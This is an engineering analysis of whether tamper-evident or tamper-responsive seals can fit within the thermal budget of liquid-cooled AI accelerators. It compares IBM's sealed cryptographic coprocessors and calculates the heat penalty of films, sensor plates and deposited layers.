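# Lidless AI accelerators, liquid cooling and the difficulty of sealing a chip against tampering

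## Lids, cold plates and tamper seals

AI accelerators, of which Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, do most of the arithmetic in training and running large AI models. Each is a package in which one or more compute dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the transistors, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base called the substrate. Researchers and legislators have proposed ways to control where these chips run and what they run. Many of these proposals need a physical seal, which would be a film, mesh or casing that either shows whether anyone has tried to reach the silicon or disables the chip in response.

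Accelerators also give off a lot of heat. The trade outlet Electronics360's *Multi-kilowatt chips make D2C cooling mandatory* (2026) puts a high-end GPU of 2017 at about 300 W and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at 1,000 to 1,400 W. It also quotes Intel's chief thermal architect, who expects 3 to 5 kW per package by around 2030. Nearly all of this heat leaves through the top of the package, which a seal would also have to cover. Whether one design can both remove the heat and seal the chip depends on how engineers build the package and its cooler.

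### From transistor to coolant

The packages discussed here are flip-chip, meaning the die lies face down. Its circuits face the substrate, which brings in power and data, and the plain back of the silicon faces up. Heat from the transistors passes through the die and leaves through the back.

In a package with a lid, the heat then crosses a thin layer of thermal interface material (TIM), the lid, a second layer of TIM and the wall of a cold plate before it reaches the coolant. The lid, or integrated heat spreader, is a metal plate fixed over the dies. The TIM may be a paste, pad, film or soft metal. It is needed because surfaces that look flat are rough at a small scale and touch at only part of their area. The TIM replaces the insulating air in the gaps between them, as the chip maker Microchip's *Thermal Interface Material* explains. IEEE EPS, a professional society for electronics packaging,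 calls the layer that touches the die TIM1 and the layer on the far side of the lid TIM2.

The cold plate is a metal block with fine channels inside. A clamp presses it onto the package while a pump drives coolant through the channels. In Nvidia's Rubin-generation servers, the coolant is three parts water to one part propylene glycol. It may enter at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. The company wants the coolant this warm because outdoor radiators can then shed the heat without refrigeration for most of the year in many climates.

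A bare-die package has no lid, so heat passes from the die through a single layer of TIM to the cold plate. *Metal TIMs 101*, published by Indium Corporation, which sells such materials, calls this layer TIM1.5. It says the layer goes on during system assembly, when the package is already on its circuit board, whereas a lidded package leaves the chip maker with TIM1 inside. A tamper layer placed against the bare silicon would probably also go on during system assembly, so the chip maker would not control that step.

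Removing the lid and one TIM measurably lowers thermal resistance. *High Efficiency Polymer based Direct Multi-jet Impingement Cooling Solution* (2023) reports tests on heated dies of 50 W each, cooled by liquid jets. The lidded package had two to three times the thermal resistance of the lidless one, mainly because of the TIM. This ratio does not apply directly to cold plates, because the jets struck the lidless silicon without any TIM, while a bare die under a cold plate still needs one layer.

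### What the lid does besides spreading heat

Silicon, metal and the substrate's laminate expand by different amounts as they warm, so a package bends as its temperature changes, and larger packages bend more. *Finding Efficiency Through Thermal Management and Hard IP* (Embedded Computing Design, 2025), an AMD-sponsored article, describes how a lid stiffens the package against this warping. In AMD's lidless packages, a stainless-steel ring around the edge of the substrate stiffens the package instead and leaves the top of the die open.

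The lid also bears the load of the cooler. Without it, the cold plate presses directly on the silicon, which is brittle. *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C*, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, reports that certain liquid coolers cracked some GPUs from Nvidia's earlier Hopper generation, and that keeping pressure even is much harder across several exposed dies than across one. In Rubin, which has a lid, the weak points would be the small silicon bridges that connect the two compute dies.

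Lidless packages also present an electrical hazard. AMD's *Lidless Flip-Chip Packages* (2025) warns that capacitors may surround the exposed die, only slightly lower than the die itself, and that conductive material must not touch them. The warning is about heat sinks, but it presumably applies equally to a tamper mesh, which is made of conductors.

An ordinary lid keeps fingers and tools off the dies, but it is not a tamper seal because it cannot record that someone took it off and put it back.

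### A budget of 50 kelvin

Engineers describe each layer of the path by its thermal resistance, the temperature difference needed to drive one watt through it, in kelvin per watt (K/W). A difference of one kelvin is the same as a difference of one degree Celsius. For a flat layer the resistance is its thickness divided by its thermal conductivity and its area. Multiplying the resistance by the area therefore gives a figure that describes the layer whatever its size. Layers in a stack add up, and the sum fixes the temperature of the transistors, the junction temperature:

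junction temperature = coolant inlet temperature + power × total thermal resistance

Nvidia does not always publish the highest junction temperature it allows, but Frore Systems, a cold plate maker, assumes 95 °C for Rubin in a thermal model that Tom's Hardware describes. With that limit and coolant entering at 45 °C, the junction can be at most 50 K hotter than the incoming coolant. For a 2,300 W chip, the total thermal resistance can therefore be at most about 0.022 K/W. This total includes the silicon, the interface materials, the lid if there is one, the cold plate, and the warming of the coolant as it flows through. At 5 kW, the limit would fall to 0.01 K/W.

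The cold plate alone uses a large share of the 50 K temperature difference. *Integrated cold plates will help realize free cooling* (Bizo, 2025), an analysis for the data-center advisory body Uptime Institute, gives a modern plate's thermal resistance as around 0.02 K/W at the flow rates the industry uses for comparison. At 2,300 W, such a plate would use 46 K and leave 4 K for everything else, so a chip of this power needs a better plate, or a larger one on a larger package. The coolant also warms as it flows. If it arrives at 45 °C and leaves at 55 °C, the available difference near the outlet falls to 40 K.

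Averages also understate the heat in the hottest parts of the chip. Arithmetic units switch far more often than cache memory, so the heat flux (the heat crossing each square centimetre) is correspondingly higher above them. The chip's power control monitors the hottest region, and the budget has to be met there. When that region nears the limit, the control lowers voltage and clock frequency, and the chip computes more slowly. Even below the limit, a hotter chip's transistors waste more current. Frore estimates that this leakage doubles with every 10 K rise in temperature.

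Any extra layer has to fit within this thermal budget. If the existing path already uses all of it, a tamper layer that adds 0.002 K/W would make the junction 4.6 K too hot at full power. The operator could supply coolant at about 40 °C instead of 45 °C, which may require chillers in a warm climate, or cut the chip's power by some 8 percent, to about 2,100 W. The only other option is to remove the same resistance elsewhere, with a better cold plate or by giving up the lid. Bizo estimates that mounting the plate almost directly on the silicon would generally allow coolant 5 to 10 °C warmer, so removing the lid could in principle offset the resistance of a thin seal.

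### Why seal an AI chip, and with what kind of seal

Seals matter because a chip's owner has physical access to it and may have reasons to evade a rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one attack, in which a voltage pulse timed to a chip's check of its firmware signature can make the chip accept unauthorised firmware. Some of the rules at stake concern location. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025. In November 2026 the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of tracking chips, was under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).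 Other proposals concern agreements between states. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification would let China and the United States keep shared commitments with more confidence that the other side was doing the same. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor. That processor could enforce limits on use, or sign a statement that a model took less than a given amount of computation to train, without revealing how the developer trained it. It would sign with a private key stored inside the enclosure. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements in that chip's name, so verification depends on keeping the key secret.

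A tamper-evident seal leaves a trace of intrusion that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion as it happens and responds by erasing keys or permanently disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, provided that tampering with a large number of devices could not go unnoticed. For promises about future use, they want tamper-responsive enclosures, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break a passive seal and keep computing.

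Inspectors can work from a sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests routine checks of a random selection of the tamper-evident enclosures around devices that log data traffic in AI data centers. If someone has opened one enclosure in a hundred and inspectors examine 300 from a large stock, they have about a 5 percent chance of missing every opened one, assuming they recognise a broken seal when they see it. They would very likely miss a single opened enclosure among tens of thousands, which is tolerable if cheating takes thousands of chips but much less so if a cheater needs only one stolen key.

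A responsive enclosure needs a sensor, typically a fine conductor that winds back and forth around the protected part. A circuit monitors the conductor's resistance or capacitance, and cutting or displacing the conductor changes the reading. The circuit needs a battery so that it keeps working when someone unplugs the machine. A false alarm could trigger a response that destroys an expensive accelerator, and a sensor close to the die would have to withstand large temperature swings as the workload changes.

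Makers of cryptographic equipment have long used both tamper evidence and tamper response, and FIPS 140-3, the North American standard for such equipment, sets levels for them. According to the summary in AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), level 2 requires tamper evidence, level 3 adds detection and response at removable covers and doors, and level 4 extends these to the entire enclosure. The nShield Connect, a network appliance that guards cryptographic keys, combines the two, with a holographic seal on its lid and switches beneath the lid. It also has vents, and Entrust's *Physical Security*, the maker's manual, mentions baffles behind them to stop anyone pushing an object through.

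### The surface to guard is the surface that sheds the heat

In an accelerator, the problem of the vent occurs at the chip itself. A designer cannot simply guard the top and cool from below, because in the jet-cooling tests only 2 to 5 percent of the heat left through the package, and the rest went into the coolant above. The top is also the side an attacker would want, because the back of the die is there, under the cooler. Infrared light passes through silicon, so a laser probe can read the transistors through the back of the die.

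Petrie and Aarne identify two places for the boundary. It can run between the chip and its cooler, where it must be "very thin and very thermally conductive", or it can enclose both. If it runs between them, all the heat passes through it, which uses up part of the 50 K. Enclosing both leaves the path from die to coolant unchanged, but the heat still has to cross the enclosure wall, either in coolant pipes that pass through it or across a heat exchanger built into it.

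## IBM's sealed cryptographic cards

IBM makes cryptographic coprocessors, which are small computers on plug-in cards. Banks and public agencies use the cards to store secret keys and compute with them inside a sealed module. The module is a working example of the tamper-responsive enclosure that Petrie and Aarne want for accelerators, though the cards use much less power than accelerators do.

The cards also address a similar security problem. In the security policy for the 4765, an older card, IBM (2012) describes applications in which one party must trust a remote computer, although whoever controls the site may gain from tampering with the computer. The later 4769 leaves the factory with a private key, which it uses to sign test messages that confirm the card is genuine and has not been tampered with. If a sensor detects an intrusion, the card erases this key and never works again, according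 to IBM's installation manual (2021).

### Mesh, metal and batteries

Makers of such modules commonly start with a circuit board under an inner metal cover, wrap it in a polymer film that carries a mesh of fine conductors, and then embed everything in resin (potting). IBM built earlier cards in the family this way but publishes less about how it built the 4769. In that card's security policy, IBM (2021) lists a metal enclosure, a circuit board and mesh sensors, but does not identify the mesh material or mention potting. The module erases its secrets when a conductor in the mesh breaks or short-circuits. The metal and the board also provide evidence of tampering, since attempts to get through them leave scratches or dents.

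The mesh lets the sensors cover the whole surface. One version of the 4758, an early card in the series, relied mainly on a contact under the cover instead of a conductive mesh, and its physical security was level 3 rather than level 4.

Lithium coin cells power the protected memory when the computer is off. They sit outside the sealed module, so the owner can replace them without opening it. If the battery voltage falls below 2.4 V, the module responds as it would to physical tampering, and the card can no longer be used.

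Erasure is fast because the card has little to erase. In the 4765, only one memory chip holds lasting secrets in readable form, and the card wipes the most critical regions within microseconds. Other chips lose their contents more slowly, but by then the keys to their encrypted data are gone. The memory also inverts its stored bits from time to time, because a bit that never changes can leave a lasting physical trace in the transistors. An accelerator's HBM holds far too much data to overwrite in microseconds, but the accelerator could encrypt that data and erase only the key.

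Before the 4765, IBM's cards could return to service after a tamper alarm, though without their old secrets. To make this possible, a card had to keep some secret through the alarm. IBM removed the feature so that the card could destroy everything it held. The designer of an accelerator enclosure would face the same choice with more money at stake. A chip that can be revived survives a false alarm, but an attacker can target whatever allows its revival.

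### Temperature as a sign of attack

The sensors monitor temperature as well as the mesh. An attacker might freeze a module before cutting into it, because chilled memory chips keep their data longer after losing power. Heat can cause errors in circuits or soften the materials around them. The limits for the 4769 are as follows.

| Condition | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Air around the card in operation | 5 °C | 40 °C |
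| Storage | 1 °C | 60 °C |
| Shipping | −34 °C | 60 °C |
| Module stops and resets, but keeps its secrets | 0 °C | 83 °C |
| Module erases its secrets permanently | −38 °C | 90 °C |

The reset and erasure thresholds have tolerances of two or three degrees. In a second policy for the same card, IBM (2023) gives −42 °C and 93 °C as the temperatures for the hardness test that level 4 requires. Both are just beyond the temperatures at which the card erases itself, even allowing for the tolerances, so the test covers the whole range in which the card still holds data that could be stolen.

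A rapid change in temperature also triggers erasure, so ordinary handling needs some care. In the data sheet for the 4770, the successor card, IBM specifies shipping in an insulated box with gel packs and warns that conditions outside the limits can permanently disable the card.

The same thresholds would not work next to an accelerator die. Frore assumes a transistor temperature of 95 °C for Rubin, which is above the temperature at which IBM's card erases its keys. A sensor close to the die would need wider limits, which would give an attacker more freedom to heat or chill the chip.

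### How 23 watts leave the module

The 4769 draws at most 23.44 W, with 20.13 W from its 12-volt supply and 3.31 W from its 3.3-volt supply. The 4770 has the same maximum. Some of this power may go to components outside the sealed module or to a USB device, so the total may slightly overstate the heat inside.

IBM's manual requires air to flow over the secure module at 300 feet per minute (about 1.5 metres per second) or more. Heat passes through the module's inner layers to its outer surface, where the air carries it away. IBM's policies do not describe those layers, but the published temperatures limit their thermal resistance. The incoming air may be as warm as 40 °C and the module resets at 83 °C, a difference of 43 K. At 23.44 W, the total thermal resistance from the temperature sensor to the air can be up to about 1.8 K/W. That is about 80 times the 0.022 K/W allowed for a 2,300 W accelerator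 with the 50 K budget described earlier. The comparison is rough, because IBM does not publish where the sensor sits and the hottest transistors may be warmer than the sensor.

The heat flux is small too. The card measures 64.4 by 167.65 mm, or about 108 cm². If all the heat left evenly through one face of that size, the flux would be:

23.44 W ÷ 108 cm² ≈ 0.22 W/cm²

The sealed module is smaller than the card, so its heat flux is higher than a figure based on the card's area. A module with half the card's area would have a flux of 0.43 W/cm².

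A polymer wrap can carry a flux of this size. If the wrap were 0.5 mm thick and conducted heat about as well as an ordinary plastic, at 0.2 watts per metre per kelvin, its thermal resistance multiplied by its area would be 25 K·cm²/W. The temperature difference across it would be about 5 K for a face as large as the card and 11 K for a face half that size, both within the 43 K. If 1,200 W, the figure Petrie and Aarne give for Nvidia's B200, passed through the same wrap over the full area of IBM's card, the difference would be about 280 K.

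Potting needs more care than the film because it is thicker. Two millimetres of plain resin with the same conductivity would add 22 K if the heat spread over the whole card, or 43 K if it spread over half, which would use up the entire allowance. Resin filled with a mineral powder can reach a conductivity of about 1 watt per metre per kelvin, and would add only 4 to 9 K. Even at 23 W, then, a designer has to consider how well the seal conducts heat, though common materials are good enough.

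The air probably limits cooling more than the wrap does. By a textbook estimate, a smooth plate about 10 cm long in air moving at 1.5 metres per second loses roughly 15 W per square metre for each kelvin of temperature difference. A plain cover the size of the card would have to be about 145 K hotter than the air to lose 23.44 W from one face. A module running at its maximum power therefore needs fins, more exposed surface or faster air. Fins can go outside the seal, so they add surface without giving an attacker a way in.

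### Patented ways to cool a sealed assembly

IBM's patents cover several ways of getting heat out of a sealed assembly. One is to conduct it through a metal cover, using a piece of metal to bridge the gap between the cover and a hot component so that the heat does not have to cross trapped air. The heat must still cross the mesh if the mesh lies outside the cover. Placing the mesh inside would only move the same thermal resistance closer to the component, where the heat flux may be higher because the heat has not yet spread out.

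Another option is to add vents, which can equalise the air pressure inside and outside. Larger vents could also let air carry heat away directly. As with the nShield's vents, any channel wide enough for useful airflow may also let in a tool. A designer has to bend the channel or surround it with sensors, and both take up space or slow the air.

A two-phase dielectric fluid avoids the opening. It does not conduct electricity, so it can touch the circuits. It boils on the hot components, and the vapour condenses on the cooler walls and runs back. Boiling absorbs a lot of heat for a small rise in temperature. The vapour spreads this heat over the whole inner surface of the enclosure, so it crosses the wall and its mesh at a much lower flux than at the chip. The wall still needs enough area and external cooling.

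These designs come from patents, which are not evidence that IBM sells a product that uses them. The manual for the 4769 and the data sheet for the 4770 specify only airflow over the outside of the module for cooling.

### What level 4 certification shows

The trade site Tech Monitor reported that the 4758 was the first product to reach level 4 of FIPS 140-1, an earlier version of the standard. Later cards reached the same level under FIPS 140-2. *Certificate #4079* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the 4769 an overall rating of 4 after testing by a laboratory of the safety company UL.

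NIST has since moved that certificate to its historical list. The stated reason is "sunsetting", meaning the validation reached its end date. This does not imply that anyone found a flaw. NIST's *Certificate #4558*, for a version of the 4770, has a sunset date of 21 September 2026.

The certificates are good evidence that a maker can surround a working computer with sensors on every side, run it at about 23 W and satisfy an independent laboratory. They are weaker evidence about determined attackers. Both list mitigation of "other attacks" as not applicable. Under FIPS 140-2, this category includes side-channel attacks, such as inferring a key from a device's power use or timing. IBM claims in its data sheet that the 4770 resists these attacks, but the certificate doesn't confirm it. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current devices, though someone did break an older IBM coprocessor.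 They still expect that states could defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

A validation also applies only to specific hardware and firmware. IBM's 2023 policy lists the exact part numbers and software versions it covers, and any other firmware needs a separate validation. Separate validations are manageable for a card that does a narrow job and changes slowly. An accelerator maker that updates its firmware often would have to validate each release, or put the security functions in a small separate processor whose firmware rarely changes. The second option fits Petrie and Aarne's proposal, which already gives the enclosure its own processor.

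### Private Machines' sealed server

The company Private Machines sells a sealed server, which has to shed far more heat than a plug-in card, so it would be a more useful precedent for accelerators if its thermal design were known. Petrie and Aarne count four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. They found little public information about how either company protects its hardware, which they attribute to the common practice in hardware security of keeping defences secret.

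An engineer judging the server as a precedent would need to know how much power it uses inside the seal, where the heat crosses the boundary and how large the boundary is at that point. The level 4 rating does not provide this information, and IBM's policies show that a maker can pass validation without publishing its heat path.

The size of a server makes the task easier. At the 0.22 W/cm² calculated for IBM's card, a server that used 500 W would need about 0.23 m² of wall to pass its heat through a polymer wrap, which is less than the top of many rack servers. A sealed server could therefore work without any exceptional material in its mesh if metal plates, heat pipes or a boiling fluid first spread the heat evenly over that wall. Private Machines may do this, or it may pass air or liquid through the boundary instead. The difference matters a great deal for accelerators, because only passing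 air or liquid through the boundary avoids the need for a large wall.

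## A tamper layer between a GPU and its cold plate, in numbers

The polymer wrap around a card like IBM's works because only about 0.2 W of heat crosses each square centimetre. An accelerator sends nearly 300 times as much heat per square centimetre through the back of its silicon. A short calculation shows which materials could sit in that path.

### The temperature rise across a flat layer

When heat crosses a flat layer, the side facing the chip becomes hotter than the side facing the coolant:

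temperature rise = heat flux × thickness ÷ thermal conductivity

Thermal conductivity, in watts per metre per kelvin (W/m·K), measures how readily a material conducts heat. Doubling either the thickness of a layer or the heat flux through it doubles the temperature rise across it.

Nvidia's B200 provides realistic inputs. Smith (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, gives its power as 1,000 W and estimates that each of its two compute dies measures somewhat over 800 mm². At 8 cm² per die, the flux is:

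1,000 W ÷ 16 cm² = 62.5 W/cm²

A 2,300 W chip with the same silicon area would have a heat flux of about 144 W/cm². The simulation study *Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025) assumes 100 W/cm² for a GPU die, which is between the two.

The calculation places the tamper layer directly on the backs of the dies. It assumes that all the heat leaves through the compute dies, which slightly overstates the flux because the HBM produces some of the heat. It also assumes that no heat spreads sideways within the layer. Finally, it treats the heat as uniform, which understates the flux at hot spots, where it matters most.

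Each result can be compared with the 50 K available for the whole path from transistor to coolant. This allows a total thermal resistance, multiplied by area, of 0.8 cm²·K/W at 1,000 W and 0.35 cm²·K/W at 2,300 W.

### Polymer films and potting

Polyimide is an obvious candidate for the film that carries a tamper mesh, because it tolerates high temperatures. DuPont lists a conductivity of 0.12 W/m·K for Kapton HN, its general-purpose polyimide, and the thinnest film on its data sheet is 25 µm. In the B200 case, with the flux in watts per square metre:

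625,000 W/m² × 0.000025 m ÷ 0.12 W/m·K ≈ 130 K

The film is about a quarter as thick as a sheet of office paper, yet at full power it alone would need more than two and a half times the temperature difference available for the entire path. DuPont rates the film for use up to 400 °C, so it would survive, but the chip could not run at full power. Even if the film were the only thermal resistance in the path, the chip would reach its temperature limit at about 380 W.

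Some grades of polyimide conduct heat better. DuPont's *Thermal conductivity properties ideal for controlling and managing heat in electronic assemblies* gives 0.46 W/m·K for Kapton MT. A 25 µm film of it would add 34 K at 1,000 W, leaving 16 K for everything else. At 2,300 W, it would add 78 K.

These figures exclude the joints on either side of the film. Bergquist's (2020) data sheet for an electrically insulating pad includes them. The pad goes between hot components and heat sinks, and has a polyimide core coated on both sides with a material that softens when warm. With a 25 µm core under light pressure, the complete joint has a thermal resistance of about 1.3 cm²·K/W, which would add 81 K at 1,000 W. Doubling the core's thickness adds about 0.45 cm²·K/W. This implies a conductivity near 0.56 W/m·K, so the core is probably one of the better-conducting grades, and a tamper film with ordinary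 polyimide would have a higher resistance.

Potting is much thicker. A filled resin might conduct about as well as the coating on Bergquist's pad, which conducts 1.5 W/m·K. At 1,000 W, one millimetre of such a resin would add more than 400 K, and even a tenth of a millimetre would add 42 K.

The table adds two materials that chip makers already use, with textbook conductivities. The value for silicon is for a warm chip; silicon conducts heat somewhat better at room temperature.

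| Layer | Thickness | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Rise at 1,000 W | Rise at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary polyimide | 25 µm | 0.12 | 130 K | 300 K |
| Heat-conducting polyimide | 25 µm | 0.46 | 34 K | 78 K |
| Insulating pad, measured with its joints | 25 µm core | – | 81 K | 185 K |
| Filled resin | 1 mm | 1.5 | 420 K | 960 K |
| Silicon dioxide | 1 µm | 1.4 | 0.45 K | 1.0 K |
| Silicon | 100 µm | 120 | 0.5 K | 1.2 K |

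Silicon dioxide conducts heat poorly, slightly worse than the filled resin. It does well in the table because chip makers can deposit it in films a thousand times thinner than potting. If a designer allowed a temperature rise of 1 K across the tamper layer at 2,300 W, the layer could be up to 83 µm thick in silicon, about 1 µm in silicon dioxide, but only 0.08 µm in ordinary polyimide.

Moving the film to the far side of a lid helps, because the lid spreads the heat first. If the lid spread it evenly over twice the area of the dies, every figure in the table would halve. Ordinary polyimide would still add 65 K at 1,000 W. The better grade would add 17 K, or 39 K at 2,300 W, and the lid and its own TIM would also use part of the temperature budget.

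A designer could also put metal posts through the polymer. Copper posts filling a tenth of the film's area would raise its average conductivity to about 40 W/m·K, and a 25 µm film would then add only about 0.4 K at 1,000 W. The posts would have to touch metal or TIM at both ends, and the mesh would have to wind around them. An attacker could drill through a post without cutting the mesh unless the posts were also part of the monitored circuit. Heat therefore rules out a continuous polymer film but not one with metal posts, which would be a more complicated device.

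### A sensor plate needs a second joint

A manufacturer could put the sensor lines on a separate plate of silicon or ceramic, then make and test it apart from the expensive accelerator. Going by the table, 100 µm of silicon would add only half a kelvin at 1,000 W. But the plate would also need a second layer of TIM, because the layer that already joins the die to the cold plate can fill the gap on only one side.

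A good TIM joint has a resistance of about 0.05 cm²·K/W. Solstice's *PTM7950*, the product page for a pad that softens and flows as the chip warms, gives a range of 0.04 to 0.08 cm²·K/W. At 0.05, the additional joint would cost:

- 3.1 K at 1,000 W
- 7.2 K at 2,300 W

The joint resists heat as much as 0.6 mm of silicon does, about six times as much as the 100 µm plate itself. A plate adds less resistance than the joint unless it is thicker than 0.6 mm. At 2,300 W, an operator with no spare margin would have to supply coolant about 7 °C cooler or cut the chip's power by about 13 percent. Bizo estimates that better phase-change TIMs between the lid and cold plate can allow coolant several degrees warmer, and the sensor plate's extra joint could cancel that gain.

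Aluminium nitride conducts heat about as well as silicon or better, but alumina, a cheaper and more common ceramic, has a thermal conductivity of only about 25 W/m·K. A 0.3 mm alumina plate would add 7.5 K at 1,000 W, not counting the joint.

The cold plate needs a thermal interface material (TIM) between it and the silicon. IEEE EPS puts the resistance of a joint filled only with air at 0.3 to more than 1 cm²·K/W. At 1,000 W, the temperature difference across such a joint would be at least 19 K and possibly more than 60 K.

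Tan (2025), in *Enhancing AI and High-Speed Computing Tests with High-Performance TIMs*, compared thermal materials for chip testing, including one with an extra metal layer. The experiment ran 400 W through samples of about 6.5 cm², almost exactly the heat flux of the B200 case. After 100 seconds, the heat source reached 56.8 °C with a pad of indium, a soft metal, and 59.2 °C with an indium pad that had aluminium foil on one face. The foil was about 13 µm thick and should have added only about 0.03 K by the layer formula. The much larger difference of 2.4 K probably arose where the stiffer foil met the neighbouring surface, though the two indium alloys also differed slightly, so the foil may not account for all of it.

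A manufacturer could avoid the second TIM joint by soldering the sensor plate to the die. *Thermal-Mechanical Modeling of Package Reflow* (2025) examines indium solder for attaching a cold plate directly to a large chip. In its simulations, the solder was soft enough to prevent excessive stress as the parts cooled after assembly. With a textbook conductivity of about 80 W/m·K, 100 µm of indium would add only 0.8 K at 1,000 W and 1.8 K at 2,300 W. The paper also considers adding a copper-tungsten layer to reduce stress, but finds that it helps little and adds thermal resistance. A soldered sensor plate would also be an extra layer, which the designer would have to justify on security grounds alone.

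### Why real joints are worse than 0.05

The thermal resistance of a joint depends on the thickness of the TIM after assembly, called the bond-line thickness, and on how well the material wets the surfaces. Solstice gives a minimum bond line of about 20 µm for its pad and a typical value below 50 µm. At the pad's conductivity of 8.5 W/m·K, those thicknesses correspond to 0.024 and 0.059 cm²·K/W, excluding contact resistance at the pad's surfaces. *The Unique Role of Thermal Test Vehicles (TTV) for TIM Characterization* (Abo Ras, 2025), a presentation from the German measurement company Berliner Nanotest, gives typical bond lines of 50 to 100 µm on bare dies. At 100 µm, the same material would add over 7 K at 1,000 W and 17 K at 2,300 W.

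Pressure squeezes the TIM thinner and improves contact. Solstice asks for 30 to 40 pounds per square inch (psi). Over 16 cm² of silicon, 40 psi is about the weight of 45 kg. Tan's measurements show how much the effect varies between materials:

| Material | Maker's conductivity (W/m·K) | At 20 psi | At 40 psi | At 100 psi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal grease | below 10 | – | 0.129 | – |
| Graphene pad | 90 | 0.161 | 0.131 | 0.103 |
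| Carbon-fibre pad | 50 | 0.252 | 0.194 | 0.135 |
| Indium pad | 75–86 | 0.445 | 0.245 | 0.116 |

*Resistance multiplied by area, in cm²·K/W.*

Indium conducts heat at least seven times as well as the grease, but at 40 psi its joint had almost twice the thermal resistance. By the layer formula, the metal itself accounts for only about 0.025 cm²·K/W of that. Nearly all the rest comes from imperfect contact, which is why higher pressure helps so much. At 100 psi, however, the load on the dies would equal the weight of more than 110 kg, which is worryingly high for brittle silicon without a lid.

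Tan's and Solstice's figures can't be compared precisely. Tan warns that different testers can give quite different results for the same material, and all of Tan's measurements are above Solstice's range. If a sensor plate's extra joint performed like Tan's grease, it would add 8 K at 1,000 W and 19 K at 2,300 W. Intel's *Thermal Design User Guide* (2025) also reports that resistance falls as pressure rises and then levels off. In its tests, metal TIMs performed best, ahead of phase-change materials and grease, the reverse of Tan's result at 40 psi. The pressure and preparation of the metal may explain the difference, since Tan says that indium needs at least 20 pressings at 70 psi before it fits the surfaces well.

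Large dies are not flat either. Silicon expands by about 2.5 parts per million per kelvin and the organic substrate beneath it by 10 to 20, so a package assembled at high temperature bends most when it is cool. Abo Ras measured a bow of 153 µm at 30 °C in a test die about 25 mm wide. The bow shrank to 121 µm at 68 °C, 99 µm at 93 °C and 79 µm at 124 °C.

If TIM like Solstice's filled a gap of 99 µm at the deepest point, it would add about 7 K there at 1,000 W and 17 K at 2,300 W. These values are pessimistic because the clamp flattens the die somewhat. In another of Abo Ras's measurements, soldering the package to a circuit board reduced the bow from 120 to 60 µm. A stiffener ring straightened the substrate but had little effect on the die. An accelerator also has several dies, whose heights vary within manufacturing tolerances, so a rigid sensor plate across all of them would rest on the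 tallest and leave thicker TIM over the others.

The die's bow changes with the workload. Abo Ras's die flattened by 54 µm between 30 and 93 °C, which is more than the thickness of a typical bond line under a lid. Repeated movement like this can push grease out of the joint or make the TIM peel away. *Impact of Non-Flat Heat Sink Surfaces on the Degradation of Thermal Greases* notes that most earlier studies of this failure used two flat surfaces, although dies often warp and large cold plates are not always flat. Such tests may therefore miss how real joints age. Abo Ras considers long-term stability much more important than initial resistance. In an ordinary server, a technician can remove the cold plate and renew the TIM above the package. A sensor plate under the cold plate would add a joint beneath the seal, and nobody could renew the TIM there without triggering or replacing the seal.

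Hot spots increase all these temperature rises. If the flux reaching the joint above the busiest circuits were three times the average, a joint of 0.05 cm²·K/W would add 9 K there at 1,000 W and 22 K at 2,300 W. *Space-CIM* (2026), a study of accelerators for spacecraft, found a severe hot spot at the core of its simulated GPU, which has to slow down above 95 °C. *Thermal-Mechanical Modeling of Package Reflow* predicts that future processors will exceed 1,000 W/cm². At that flux, the same joint alone would use the whole 50 K.

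Adding metal above the chip only partly reduces its temperature swings. *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects* (2026) simulated a stacked accelerator whose power rises and falls within milliseconds. Adding 3 or 10 mm of copper to the cold plate reduced the swings by only 17 to 45 percent, because heat moves too slowly through the die for the copper to absorb short bursts. The copper also raised the temperature around which the chip operated by up to 7.7 K.

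### Films made on the back of the die

A film that the chip maker deposits on the back of the silicon needs no additional TIM, because it grows directly on the surface and bends with the die. The existing TIM goes on top. A simple design would place metal sensor lines between two films of silicon dioxide, which insulate them from the silicon and the TIM. With 1 µm of oxide on each side, the films would raise the chip's temperature by about 0.9 K at 1,000 W and 2.1 K at 2,300 W. Copper lines 10 µm thick would add less than 0.05 K in either case. At 2,300 W, an operator could offset the whole layer's effect with coolant about 2 °C cooler or roughly 4 percent less power. Deposited oxide may conduct heat somewhat less well than the textbook value, but even at half that conductivity, the films would raise the temperature less than the sensor plate's extra joint would.

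The insulator has to be inorganic or extremely thin. The French research institute CEA-Leti developed a shield for the backs of security chips that, according to CEA's *Shielding chip backsides from physical attacks* (2017), has a winding metal line between two polymer layers. If each layer were 5 µm of ordinary polyimide, the two would add 52 K at 1,000 W. Silicon dioxide might replace the polymer, but the design would still be a poor match for a bare die under a cold plate, because the clamp would press for years on silicon that the design deliberately weakens. *A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips* describes the weakening structures, which make the die break if an attacker grinds it thinner.

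Unlike a sensor plate, a deposited film has to come from the chip maker, who would process the back of each wafer, so it could not be added to accelerators already in use. The film covers only the dies the maker deposits it on, so the HBM and the substrate would need separate protection.

### Could a published copper shield carry the heat?

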